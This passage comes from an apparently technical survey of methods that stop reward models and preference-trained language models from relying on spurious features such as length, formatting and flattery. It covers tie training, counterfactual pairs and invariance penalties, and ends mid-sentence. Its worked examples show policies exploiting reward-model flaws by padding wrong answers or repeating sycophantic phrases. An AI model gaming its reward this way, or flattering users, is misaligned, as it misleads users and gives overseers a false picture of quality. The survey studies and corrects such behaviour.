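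Experiments with these methods mostly test label noise or general changes in the data. Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, mixed reversed preferences into the training signal, and used a reward model to compare the trained model's responses with the dataset's chosen ones. Without added noise, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 won 27.2% of comparisons and DPO won 29.8%. With 60% of preferences reversed, DPO-PRO won 24.1% and DPO won 21.8%. At that noise level, the training signal is wrong more often than right, so a method that learns less from it has an advantage.

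General robustness also gave mixed results in Jian and Yang's tests. When the mix of groups changed, WDPO raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 78.9% for the Qwen model but lowered it from 83.4% to 80.9% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Rakhmasari and colleagues compared DPO, Dr. DPO and Group Robust Preference Optimization on questions about European financial regulation, with 359 training pairs and 100 test questions. Language-model judges scored the three methods almost identically, at 2.09, 2.07 and 2.06 out of 5. The answers averaged 237, 223 and 200 words, respectively, but the experiment did not test whether a weaker preference for length made them shorter.

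Kim and colleagues do give one example that resembles a shortcut. They trained a language model to write reward functions for a maternal health programme in which staff can call only a limited number of women each week. When asked to prioritize the youngest and oldest women, the model trained with DPO also rewarded low education and low income, which the request did not mention. The model trained with DPO-PRO left out income but still rewarded low education.

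## Counterfactual pairs and ties

Someone creates counterfactual data by taking a training example and changing only the spurious feature. The original and the changed version together show which feature is spurious, and methods that aim for robustness to arbitrary shifts lack this information.

In classification, an edited copy of an example keeps the original's label. If an image of a waterbird is edited to replace the lake with a forest, the label is still "waterbird", so the background is less useful for predicting the label when a network trains on both images. Language researchers have used such edits for text classification and for reducing gender bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that generic edits, which target no particular feature, can fail because they are not diverse enough.

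Preference data allow two versions of this method. A developer can pad the rejected response and keep the label, which creates a bias-conflicting pair, or compare a response with its own padded copy, which is a tie if padding makes no difference to quality. A classifier's labels cannot record a tie, because "waterbird" and "landbird" each describe a single image. The nearest equivalent is an extra loss term that penalizes different outputs for the two versions of an image.

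### Biased rewrites of rejected responses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested counterfactual pairs that keep the original preference label. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response unchanged. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on these pairs and extra examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

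The main measure was miscalibration, the share of controlled test pairs on which a reward model disagrees with the human majority. It fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, averaged over the five features. The gap between how often models and people chose the response with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

The average combines very different results for individual biases. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the models chose structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses less often.

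This design predictably causes overcorrection. The response without the added feature wins every new pair, so lowering the feature's weight keeps reducing the loss on those pairs even after the weight reaches zero. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with impartial annotators, suppose we add 300 pairs in which a correct, shorter response beats an incorrect, padded one. The correct response now wins 80% of the time when it is longer and 90% of the time when it is shorter. The fitted length weight falls from 0 to −0.41, a penalty for length that the annotators never expressed.

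### The gradient of a tie

Moya and colleagues, who showed how spurious features gain weight in DPO, propose a remedy called tie training. It adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, picks each winner by coin flip and leaves the loss function unchanged. Training on a tie has a natural stopping point, where the model favors neither response.

Suppose responses A and B have the same core features, and let d be the difference in their spurious features. In a linear reward model, the margin of A over B is m = w_s·d, since the core features cancel. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

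ℓ = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

Its derivative with respect to m is ½[σ(m) − σ(−m)] = ½ tanh(m/2). The gradient is therefore ½ tanh(m/2) d for the spurious weights and zero for the core weights.

For example, suppose A is longer and the reward model scores it 2 points higher than B. If the coin flip makes A the winner, the loss pulls the margin up with a strength of 1 − σ(2) = 0.12. If B wins, the loss pulls it down with a strength of 0.88. The average is a downward pull of 0.38. When the model scores A and B equally, both pulls are 0.5, so the tie has no average effect.

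The effect on the final weights follows from the small-margin formula used earlier. Suppose there are t ties for every ordinary pair, and the squared spurious difference in each tie is q. With β = 1, one core feature and one spurious feature, the spurious weight becomes

w_s = 2(S_cc μ_s − S_cs μ_c) / [S_cc(S_ss + tq) − S_cs²].

Ties change only the denominator, so they can shrink the weight but cannot reverse its sign. As long as margins stay small, a tie with twice the spurious difference counts four times as much, because q is a square.

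The table shows the results of applying this to the four cases of 1,000 pairs, using exact logistic fits. The last column shows the results after adding 1,000 ties with the same length difference as the ordinary pairs.

| Case | Length weight, ERM | Length weight, balancing | Length weight, 1,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators judge correctness only | 0 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Annotators also like length | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.33 |
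| Annotators also dislike length | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.20 |
| Annotators judge correctness only, but the model cannot detect it | 0.49 | 0 | 0.24 |

With impartial annotators, the ties do not change the correct reward, whereas balancing, product of experts and group DRO all added a length penalty. Unlike those methods, ties add new information about which responses are equally good.

Ties correct the model gradually. When annotators like length, reducing the weight on length from 0.90 to 0.05 takes about 10,000 ties. The weight on correctness does not fall, and with 1,000 ties it rises slightly, from 1.30 to 1.35. In the last case, ties remove the model's only useful evidence, as balancing did.

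### Hotels with reversed correlations

Moya and colleagues tested ties on the small neural network and the hotel task described earlier. When ties made up 25% of the network's training data, its accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70%. The benefit was hard to see with small training sets, where ordinary estimation error dominated.

For the hotel task, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 ordinary pairs plus enough ties to make up 30% of the total. Each tie compared two hotels of nearly equal value. In high-contrast ties, one hotel, picked at random, had the most attractive spurious details and the other had the least attractive. In low-contrast ties, the spurious details followed the hotels' values, so the details also differed little.

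| Training data | Correlation intact | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| High-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both sets of ties add the same amount of data, so extra data can't explain the 10-point difference between them under reversal. In a separate series of runs, accuracy under reversal rose by 11.4 points when ties made up only 10% of the data and by 22.3 points when they made up half.

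The correction seems incomplete. A model that ignored the spurious details should do about equally well on all three tests, but the model trained on high-contrast ties did worst on the one without the correlation. These ties changed all the spurious details together, from least to most attractive. Because ties only correct for the contrasts they contain, the model may have learned to ignore that combined change while still reacting to building age or lobby size separately.

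### Choosing ties by their margin

A tie on which the model is already indifferent adds nothing, so some ties must be worth more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, measure reliance on spurious features by the average squared spurious part of the margin,

E = E[(w_s·Δφ_s)²],

and calculate how much a small extra weight on tie j would reduce it. For log-linear policies, the reduction is proportional to

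tanh(m_j/2) · ⟨∇_s E, K⁻¹d_j⟩.

The tanh factor is the strength of the tie's gradient. The other factor measures whether moving the weights along the tie's contrast reduces reliance once the ordinary pairs have readjusted the core weights. K is the curvature of the loss after that readjustment. The other factor can have the opposite sign from the margin, so some ties make the bias worse. When the researchers added ties one at a time and retrained a log-linear model, the formula predicted the direction of the change in 99.8% of cases.

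The full calculation takes a lot of compute for a language model. A simpler rule, which only requires scoring the responses, is to pick the ties with the largest absolute margins. Among rules that use only margins, this one gives the largest expected reduction if the ties' spurious differences follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as in the training data.

The language-model experiments again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. In a new hotel task, each response was a full hotel profile, and the researchers made ties by replacing seven irrelevant details of the chosen hotel with another hotel's. The second task used real pairs of safe and unsafe responses, with the safe one always preferred. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each response and usually gave the safe one more. Each tie compared a safe response with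 the same text without emojis.

| Task and test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | – | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

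The reversed test alone could mislead, because a model that had learned to favour text without emojis would also do well on it. The test with no correlation checks for this, and selection improves results there too. With the full pool, the gap between the two tests nearly disappears on hotels, but 8.5 points remain on emojis, so the model still favours emojis somewhat. Selection also did better in a rerun with Qwen3-4B, with 62.6% against 27.2% on reversed hotels and 71.1% against 63.4% on reversed emojis, but the rerun used a single random seed.

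These hotel results are not comparable with those of the earlier task, where the model without ties scored 64.2% under reversal. Using every tie worked better than using the best 500. Selecting ties is therefore mainly useful when each one takes a lot of work, for instance because a person has to check it.

All these models trained on ordinary pairs and ties together from the start. Moya and colleagues also tried continuing from a model already trained on the ordinary pairs. With all 2,000 hotel ties, this raised accuracy without the correlation from 73.4% to 86.9%, but it also raised the mean squared margin between tied responses from 27.4 to 32.8. Training on both from the start reduced that margin to 0.5. Accuracy can therefore improve while the reward becomes more sensitive to details that should not matter.

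### Responses borrowed from other prompts

The experiments so far required someone to name the spurious feature. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by pairing prompts with responses written for other prompts. A response moved to a new prompt keeps its length, formatting and stock phrases but is no longer relevant.

For each prompt, the researchers borrowed the chosen and rejected responses from two other randomly drawn examples. They created eight new pairs by labeling each of the prompt's own two responses as better than each of the four borrowed ones, and six more by labeling every pair of borrowed responses a tie. They then scored half of these new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This expanded the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

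They trained two versions of Gemma-2-9b-it as pairwise reward models, which read both responses together and predict which is better. One was trained on the original data and the other on the expanded data. They then used each version to label data for a DPO policy.

| Measure | Original data | Expanded data |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
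| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| DPO policy, length-controlled win rate | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| DPO policy, average response length | 2,416 characters | 1,723 characters |

In another test, the researchers added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in training. The reward model trained on the expanded data was less likely to pick answers with the prefix when choosing the best of several answers.

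The ties contributed little. Without them, the policy's length-controlled win rate was 51.7%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, was slightly higher (8.44, against 8.31 with ties). This is probably because the other new pairs already have the same effect. A prompt's own responses are, on average, no longer or more heavily formatted than borrowed ones, so these pairs also increase S_ss without adding to μ_s. *RRM* is therefore good evidence for counterfactual data in general but weak evidence for ties.

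Borrowing can also miss spurious features that depend on the prompt. A response that flatters one user's opinion may not flatter another's, so the flattery can disappear when the response moves to a new prompt. Borrowing also treats responses as tied even when one is better regardless of the prompt. An arithmetic error is wrong anywhere, yet a borrowed solution with an error ties with a borrowed solution without one. This may contribute to the drop on reasoning, although Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code suffer less from such artefacts. The theory of tie training doesn't cover borrowed responses, because they differ in core features as well as spurious ones.

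*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces a related method, Crome, which combines ties with edits to core features. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt and rewrites responses to be better or worse on each one. The resulting pairs train the reward model to respond to those qualities, while the ties train it to ignore other differences.

### When tied responses are not equally good

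Suppose an edit changes quality by k units for each unit of length it adds. The margin of the supposed tie is then (w_s + k w_c)d, and training it towards zero pulls the length weight w_s towards −k w_c instead of zero. With a correctness weight w_c of 1.39, padding that lowers quality by 0.2 units per unit of length pulls the length weight towards +0.28, because the model has to reward length to offset the lost quality. An edit that accidentally adds a useful detail pulls the length weight towards a negative value.

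Moya and colleagues find that near-ties work almost as well as exact ties, but their linear simulations draw the quality difference independently of the spurious difference. Independent quality differences average out, though they shrink the core weights somewhat. An edit that always makes responses slightly worse introduces a consistent bias, so researchers need to check both that the two versions are close in quality and that neither is better on average.

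Ties declared by annotators have a similar weakness. An annotator who likes length will call two responses equal when the longer one is slightly worse. The annotator's preferences for length and quality cancel, so training on the tie would preserve the preference for length. To remove that preference, the ties have to come from edits or from judges who don't share it.

Selecting ties by their margin makes such errors more harmful. In the hotel and emoji tasks, the two responses are equally good by construction, so a large margin can only come from the spurious details. In a natural pool, a large margin may correctly reflect that one response is better. Selection would then favour the false ties, much as Just Train Twice can favour mislabelled pairs. The filter in *RRM* carries the same risk, since it keeps a tie only if the first model gave one response a probability of at least 70%.

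### Traces of the rewriting model

A language model that rewrites responses also leaves its own patterns of phrasing in them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies a related problem in preference pairs generated by a single pair of models. DPO picked up systematic signals in these pairs besides the intended preference, and the margin and accuracy on training pairs rose without a matching improvement in the policy.

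In Bharadwaj and colleagues' new training pairs, the winner is an original response and the loser is always GPT-4o's biased rewrite of a rejected response, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning to score GPT-4o's phrasing lower. Rewriting both responses, as the researchers did for their test pairs, would be a simple improvement.

Ties with balanced labels are much safer in this respect. The rewritten response wins half the time, so traces of rewriting cannot predict the winner. Training on the tie reduces the reward model's dependence on these traces, as it does for other spurious differences. Balanced labels don't protect against any change in quality that comes with the new phrasing.

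### Ties in existing preference data

Some preference datasets already contain pairs that are tied on correctness but labeled as preferences. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught a language model new facts using reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO penalizes these correct answers, along with their style, as if they were mistakes.

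Their method has a second language model judge each rejected answer and reverses the pair's label if the answer is correct. Each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer. If p = 1/3, reversed pairs have a weight of 0.5 but are twice as common as the other pairs. Their total effect on style therefore exactly cancels that of the other pairs at the start of training, provided that all pairs differ in style in the same way.

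The balance holds only at the start of training. Once the model has learned a factual margin of 2, a pair with a factual error pushes on style with a strength of 0.12 instead of 0.5, while the reversed pairs still push at full strength. The model then begins to penalize the style of the reference answers. Randomly labelled ties would not have this effect, because their push disappears once the model scores both answers equally. Yamamoto and Kawahara limit training to stay near the starting point. Their method improved the accuracy of the model's answers, while ordinary DPO did not. However, accuracy on factual questions does not measure how much the model still relies on style.

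Natural ties can also do harm. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, worked on translation and summarization and found that tied pairs could reduce task performance. They avoided the loss by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with versions that treat a tie as a third possible outcome. In one of these, due to Roger Davidson, the probability of a tie is

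ν / (ν + e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2)),

where ν sets how common ties are. The resulting loss is also lowest at a margin of zero, but its gradient is smaller than that of a coin-flip tie, and the two coincide as ν approaches zero. A natural tie may balance a more accurate translation against a more fluent one, so pulling the two scores together can weaken core features as well as spurious ones.

It is uncertain how far the results for constructed ties carry over to natural data. Both tie-training papers used planted spurious features and language models with only 1 or 4 billion parameters. The planted correlations were also far stronger than the length bias in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined. Moya and colleagues name tests on natural preference data as an important next step. One such test could be to pad or shorten answers to mathematics problems without changing their correctness,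 add the resulting ties to an ordinary preference dataset, and measure the trained reward model's Easy and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench.

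## Penalizing dependence on named features

Unlike tie training, which needs new pairs, an invariance penalty works with the existing ones. It penalizes statistical dependence between the reward and the spurious feature. The developer only has to measure the feature in each response, by counting words for length or having a language model rate flattery.

The hard part is deciding what independence should mean, because even an ideal reward correlates with length when better responses tend to be longer.

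### Invariance across environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, such as photographs from different countries. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's. Pooling the pictures hides the fact that grass predicts "cow" better in one country than in the other, while the animal's shape is equally informative in both.

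Invariant risk minimization (IRM) seeks a representation for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. The practical version fixes that classifier at w = 1 and penalizes any environment that would prefer another value:

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)²],

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and Φ is the predictor. For preference pairs, w multiplies every margin, and the penalty becomes λ(Eₑ[m σ(−m)])². It is zero when no environment's loss would fall if all margins grew or shrank together. As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes, the original guarantee covers linear representations and classifiers, and it requires sufficiently diverse environments.

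Preference datasets from different sources could serve as environments for IRM. In the data that Singhal and colleagues examined, if length were the only feature, the best-fitting reward for the longer response would be 0.23 on WebGPT and 0.54 on RLCD, so IRM would treat length as unstable. But quality can look even less stable. In the earlier example of factual questions and creative writing, label noise alone gave quality a best-fitting weight of 2.20 in one domain and 0.62 in the other. And if annotators in every environment like length equally, IRM would treat length as invariant.

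### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, need only one environment, but they have to measure the spurious feature Z and know how the data arose. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z set to z. Nobody observes both versions of a text, so they derive consequences that ordinary data can reveal. These depend on the causal structure:

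- If the label causes the text, as when a film reviewer writes to explain a star rating, f(X) must be independent of Z given the label. This is conditional independence.
- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links Z to the label, f(X) must be independent of Z overall. This is marginal independence.
- If the text causes the label but the link comes from how someone selected the examples, conditional independence applies again, provided the link is purely spurious.

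To enforce either condition, they penalize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. The marginal penalty compares the predictions for Z = 0 with those for Z = 1, and the conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each label.

The wrong penalty can do harm. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues changed "the" and "a" in product reviews so that these words carried a spurious signal about the rating. Because the rating causes the text, the conditional penalty was the right one. Under that penalty, reversing the signal changed 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% under the best marginal penalty, which also reduced accuracy. In another experiment where the label caused the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

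Most preference labels fit the second case, because annotators read the responses before choosing. RLCD fits the first case, because its labels come from the prompts used to generate the responses and so exist before the text. A developer who mixes such datasets might need a different penalty for each.

The theory also assumes that the parts of the text unaffected by Z are statistically independent of Z. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that when the two share a common cause, their method discards more information than necessary. Quality and length often share a common cause, since a well-informed writer may produce answers that are more accurate and more detailed.

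### When quality and length are correlated

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 70% of the longer responses are correct but only 30% of the shorter ones. Suppose the reward gives *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being the longer response. The longer responses average 0.7*a* + *b* and the shorter ones average 0.3*a*. For the reward to be uncorrelated with length, these averages must be equal, so *b* = −0.4*a*.

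The correct response still scores higher in every pair, but by 0.6a when it is longer and 1.4a when it is shorter. If quality came in degrees, a longer response would score lower than a shorter one whenever its advantage in quality was less than 40% of the gap between correct and incorrect. Training a policy on this reward would encourage it to leave out useful content.

Requiring the score to be independent of length given quality avoids the problem. Within both the correct and the incorrect responses, longer and shorter ones have equal average scores only if b = 0. But enforcing this condition requires quality labels, which preference data usually lack.

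Conditioning on the choice is an imperfect substitute. Of the longer responses that impartial annotators choose, 90% are correct, compared with 63% of the shorter ones. Length therefore still predicts quality among chosen responses, and the longer and shorter ones have equal averages only if b = −0.27a. The same holds for rejected responses, with the same value of b.

| The reward has no correlation with length... | Impartial annotators | Annotators who like length |
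|---|---|---|
| across all responses (marginal) | b = −0.40a | b = −0.40a |
| within chosen and within rejected responses | b = −0.27a | b = −0.12a |
| among equally correct responses | b = 0 | b = 0 |

If the labels were always right, the second and third rows would coincide, so conditioning on the label suits tasks with clean labels.

Zero correlation is also weaker than independence. Full marginal independence would require longer and shorter responses to have the same distribution of scores. Since 70% of one group and 30% of the other are correct, this is possible only if longer correct responses score the same as shorter incorrect ones, and longer incorrect responses score the same as shorter correct ones. Every pair in the data is one of these two combinations, so every margin would be zero. The conflict is less extreme with real responses, which vary in many other ways, but a stricter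 measure of dependence does not solve the problem.

### Marginal and conditional penalties on reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied both MMD penalties to reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. Their causal diagram implies the marginal penalty, which compares the rewards of responses with different values of the feature. They also tested the conditional penalty, which makes this comparison separately among chosen and rejected responses.

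In the sycophancy experiment, the chosen response began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs, and the rejected response began with it in the other 20%. After PPO, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of test prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The users in these prompts suggest the correct answer, so the phrase is accurate, and the test measures how often the model repeats a learned phrase more than how willing it is to endorse mistakes.

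The labels here are clean, which suits the conditional penalty. By the arithmetic above, the marginal penalty should have overcorrected and made the phrase even rarer. One possible reason it didn't is that the penalty conflicts with fitting the labels, so training results in a compromise between the two.

Results differed on IMDB film reviews, where Wang and colleagues trained on data in which all positive reviews mentioned a certain concept, such as music. Averaged over three concepts, accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept was 74% with the ordinary reward model, 88% with the marginal penalty and 58% with the conditional one. The conditional version had the smallest bias, but its accuracy was barely better than chance, which leaves little room for bias. On Yelp restaurant reviews both penalties raised accuracy above 94%, and on Amazon shoe reviews the conditional version did best.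 The researchers leave the explanation to future work.

### PRISM

Ye and colleagues penalize several features at once with a method called PRISM. It measures length and vocabulary diversity by rule, and GPT-4o scores other features, including sycophancy and tone, from 0 to 10. The loss is the average over pairs of

−log σ(m − λ₁K), plus λ₂ Σⱼ ρ(r, Φⱼ)².

Here Φⱼ is the value of feature j, and ρ is its correlation with the reward across all responses in a batch. The kernel term K is a weighted average of exp(−(Φⱼ(x, y⁺) − Φⱼ(x, y⁻))²/ωⱼ²) over the features, where ωⱼ sets the scale for feature j. K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features and close to 0 when they differ greatly.

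K does not depend on the reward, so it works like a margin that is larger for pairs whose responses have similar features. This gives those pairs more influence, but only by about 10% at most, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. K also has the same value whichever response is longer, so it does not distinguish bias-aligned pairs from bias-conflicting ones. Only the squared correlation can therefore directly discourage dependence on a spurious feature, and it is a marginal penalty, like the correlation penalties in *ODIN* and bias fitting.

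The theoretical guarantee bounds the expected loss of reward functions in a limited class defined by the kernel. It assumes that changes such as padding form a mathematical group and leave the kernel's value unchanged. But the kernel in the experiments is calculated from features such as length, so padding changes its value. A fine-tuned language model is also not confined to that class of functions, and the bound does not cover data in which the spurious correlation has changed.

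PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 84.7% for an ordinary reward model from the project that assembled the training data. On RM-Bench, it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's reward on RM-Bench had near-zero correlations with length, tone and sycophancy, while an ordinary reward model's reward correlated strongly with length.

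These near-zero correlations are hard to reconcile with the RM-Bench accuracies. PRISM scored 90.6% on Easy and 46.9% on Hard, a gap of 43.7 points. The Skywork model, which had no penalty, had a gap of 42.4 points. By this measure, PRISM depends on style as much as the Skywork model does, although the two models had different training data.

A possible explanation is that the correlation pools responses to different prompts. Suppose the responses to an arithmetic question have 50 and 100 tokens and score 0 and 1, while the responses to a request for advice have 250 and 300 tokens and score −0.25 and 0.75. The correlation between score and length is zero, yet the longer response scores one point higher on both prompts. A reward model can produce this result by lowering all its scores by the same amount for each prompt that calls for long answers, which leaves every margin and the Bradley-Terry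 loss unchanged. Calculating the correlation from differences between responses to the same prompt would prevent this.

The choice of features matters too. The features Ye and colleagues extract for training include a GPT-4o rating of how helpful and informative a response is. If the penalty applies to all of them, as their description suggests, it penalizes the reward model for tracking helpfulness. They acknowledge that the method depends on knowing the shortcuts in advance.

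### Penalizing mutual information

A correlation of zero can hide a curved relationship, for instance if the reward favours medium-length responses. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore use mutual information, which is zero only if two variables are fully independent. Their method, DIR, aims to maximize

I(preference; x, y₁, y₂) − λ I(preference; b),

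where "preference" is the reward model's prediction and b records the spurious feature, such as whether the chosen response is longer. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first term. For the second, a small classifier q tries to predict b from Δh, the difference between the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The penalty over a batch of B pairs is

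(1/B) Σᵢ [log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ)].

The penalty is large when the classifier predicts each pair's own b much better than the b of a random pair. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails. The published loss has an extra minus sign that would reward dependence if taken literally, but the text makes clear that the loss is meant to penalize it.

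The margin is a function of Δh, so it can't contain more information about b than Δh does. The penalty is an upper bound on that information only if the classifier approximates the true relationship closely enough. If Δh encodes length in a form the classifier misses, the penalty can be small even though the dependence remains.

Because Δh always subtracts the rejected response from the chosen one, DIR aims for independence given the label, which means that margins should have the same distribution in bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs. With impartial but fallible annotators, a reward based only on correctness doesn't meet this condition, because it matches their choices more often in bias-aligned pairs than in bias-conflicting ones. DIR does avoid PRISM's loophole, because anything the prompt adds to both scores cancels out.

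In their experiment on length, Li and colleagues trained a reward model on Skywork's preference data, in which chosen responses are shorter on average than rejected ones. The reward's correlation with length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Policies trained with PPO from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nevertheless improved, averaging 66.2% on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, compared with 63.3% for Skywork's own reward model and 63.1% for Shen and colleagues' product of experts.

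Results were clearer for biases that the researchers had added to the data. With the *From Lists to Emojis* data, which contains added bold text and lists, the preference for bold fell from 89.0% to 51.2% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%. RewardBench accuracy rose on difficult chat, safety and reasoning but fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on ordinary chat. In another test, the researchers added a flattering phrase to 80% of training pairs, usually to the chosen response. Adding the phrase to rejected test responses lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 86.4% to 79.7%, but lowered DIR's only from 87.2% to 86.2%.

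The strength of the penalty makes a large difference on RM-Bench.

| Penalty strength | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| λ = 10 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |

Most of the style bias remains at λ = 1, the setting used in the main experiments. At λ = 10, the gap between Easy and Hard shrinks from 41 points to 10, and the score on Normal falls by 2.3 points. Li and colleagues call this overcorrection because RewardBench accuracy dropped significantly. That drop could come partly from losing a helpful shortcut and partly from losing information about quality that correlates with length, but RewardBench cannot separate the two effects.

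### Recovering the features behind a response

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) remove spurious information before training the reward model. They assume that hidden variables Z generate each prompt and response, and that the text contains enough information to recover them. Given a measured proxy S for the spurious feature, they divide Z into Z_S, which depends on S, and Z_C, which is independent of S. The reward model takes only an estimate of Z_C as input.

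Their theorem states that Z_C is identifiable, meaning that a model that matches the data distribution recovers the same information, though possibly in a different form. The key assumption is that S has a rich enough influence: the probability of any event that involves Z_S must change for at least two values of S. The method, CARD, trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses text into a few variables and reconstructs it, with the loss

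reconstruction error + β KL(q(Z|T) ‖ p(Z|S)) + λ HSIC(Z_C, S).

T is the text. The KL term keeps the estimated variables close to a distribution that may vary with S, and the HSIC term, which measures dependence, penalizes any remaining link between Z_C and S. A small network then learns a reward from Z_C with the Bradley-Terry loss.

This is marginal independence by definition. If S is length and correct responses tend to be longer, correctness depends on S and belongs to Z_S, so CARD discards it. The theorem guarantees recovery of everything independent of length, which may not include everything that makes a response good.

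The experiments used planted biases and small language models (BERT and GPT-2), and they did not train a policy on the rewards. The table shows the lowest accuracy across test sets with different strengths of the planted correlation.

| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept in shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
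| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD is the only method clearly above chance on both tests, but not by much. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all the autoencoder's variables, including the spurious ones, reached 55%. Most of CARD's 29-point gain over the ordinary model therefore came from the new representation, and removing Z_S added five points. Removing Z_S had a larger effect on a separate measure of bias, reducing it from 0.42 to 0.15.

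A second theorem uses several annotators instead of S. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, and it recovers the variables that all of them use. These are the core features only if every annotator uses every core feature and no spurious feature influences all the annotators. Disagreement about flattery could therefore expose it as spurious, but length would count as a core feature if every annotator liked it. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a measured S.

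## Why a debiased reward can still fail when a policy is optimized

Researchers tested most of these corrections on fixed sets of response pairs, much as they judge an image classifier by its worst-group accuracy on fixed test images. But a policy trained on the corrected scores produces more of whatever scores highly, including kinds of response that are rare in the test set.

### High accuracy and a worse policy

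Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, 39% are wrong but not padded, and 1% are wrong and heavily padded. A reward model gives correct answers a score of 2, unpadded wrong answers 0, and padded wrong answers 6. On pairs of one correct and one wrong answer drawn from this policy, it ranks 97.5% correctly, because only one wrong answer in 40 is padded.

Under the usual reinforcement learning objective, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The table shows what happens with β = 1 and with best-of-N selection.

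| | Correct | Wrong | Wrong and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Share before optimization | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| After reinforcement learning, all scores halved | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| Best of 16 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Best of 256 | 8% | 0% | 92% |

Reinforcement learning makes this policy less accurate, even though the reward model almost always ranks pairs correctly. Halving every score changes no rankings, but training then raises accuracy to 73%. As Lamparth and colleagues note, PPO implementations often divide scores by their standard deviation, which would cancel the halving, but the relative gaps between scores would still matter. Lowering only the padded answers' score from 6 to 3 also preserves every ranking, and would raise accuracy to 88%.

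Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, not their size. But with 256 samples, it finds a padded answer 92% of the time.

### Sycophancy under optimization

A formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, gives the general condition for a behaviour to become more common. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The optimal policy π\* then differs from the reference model by

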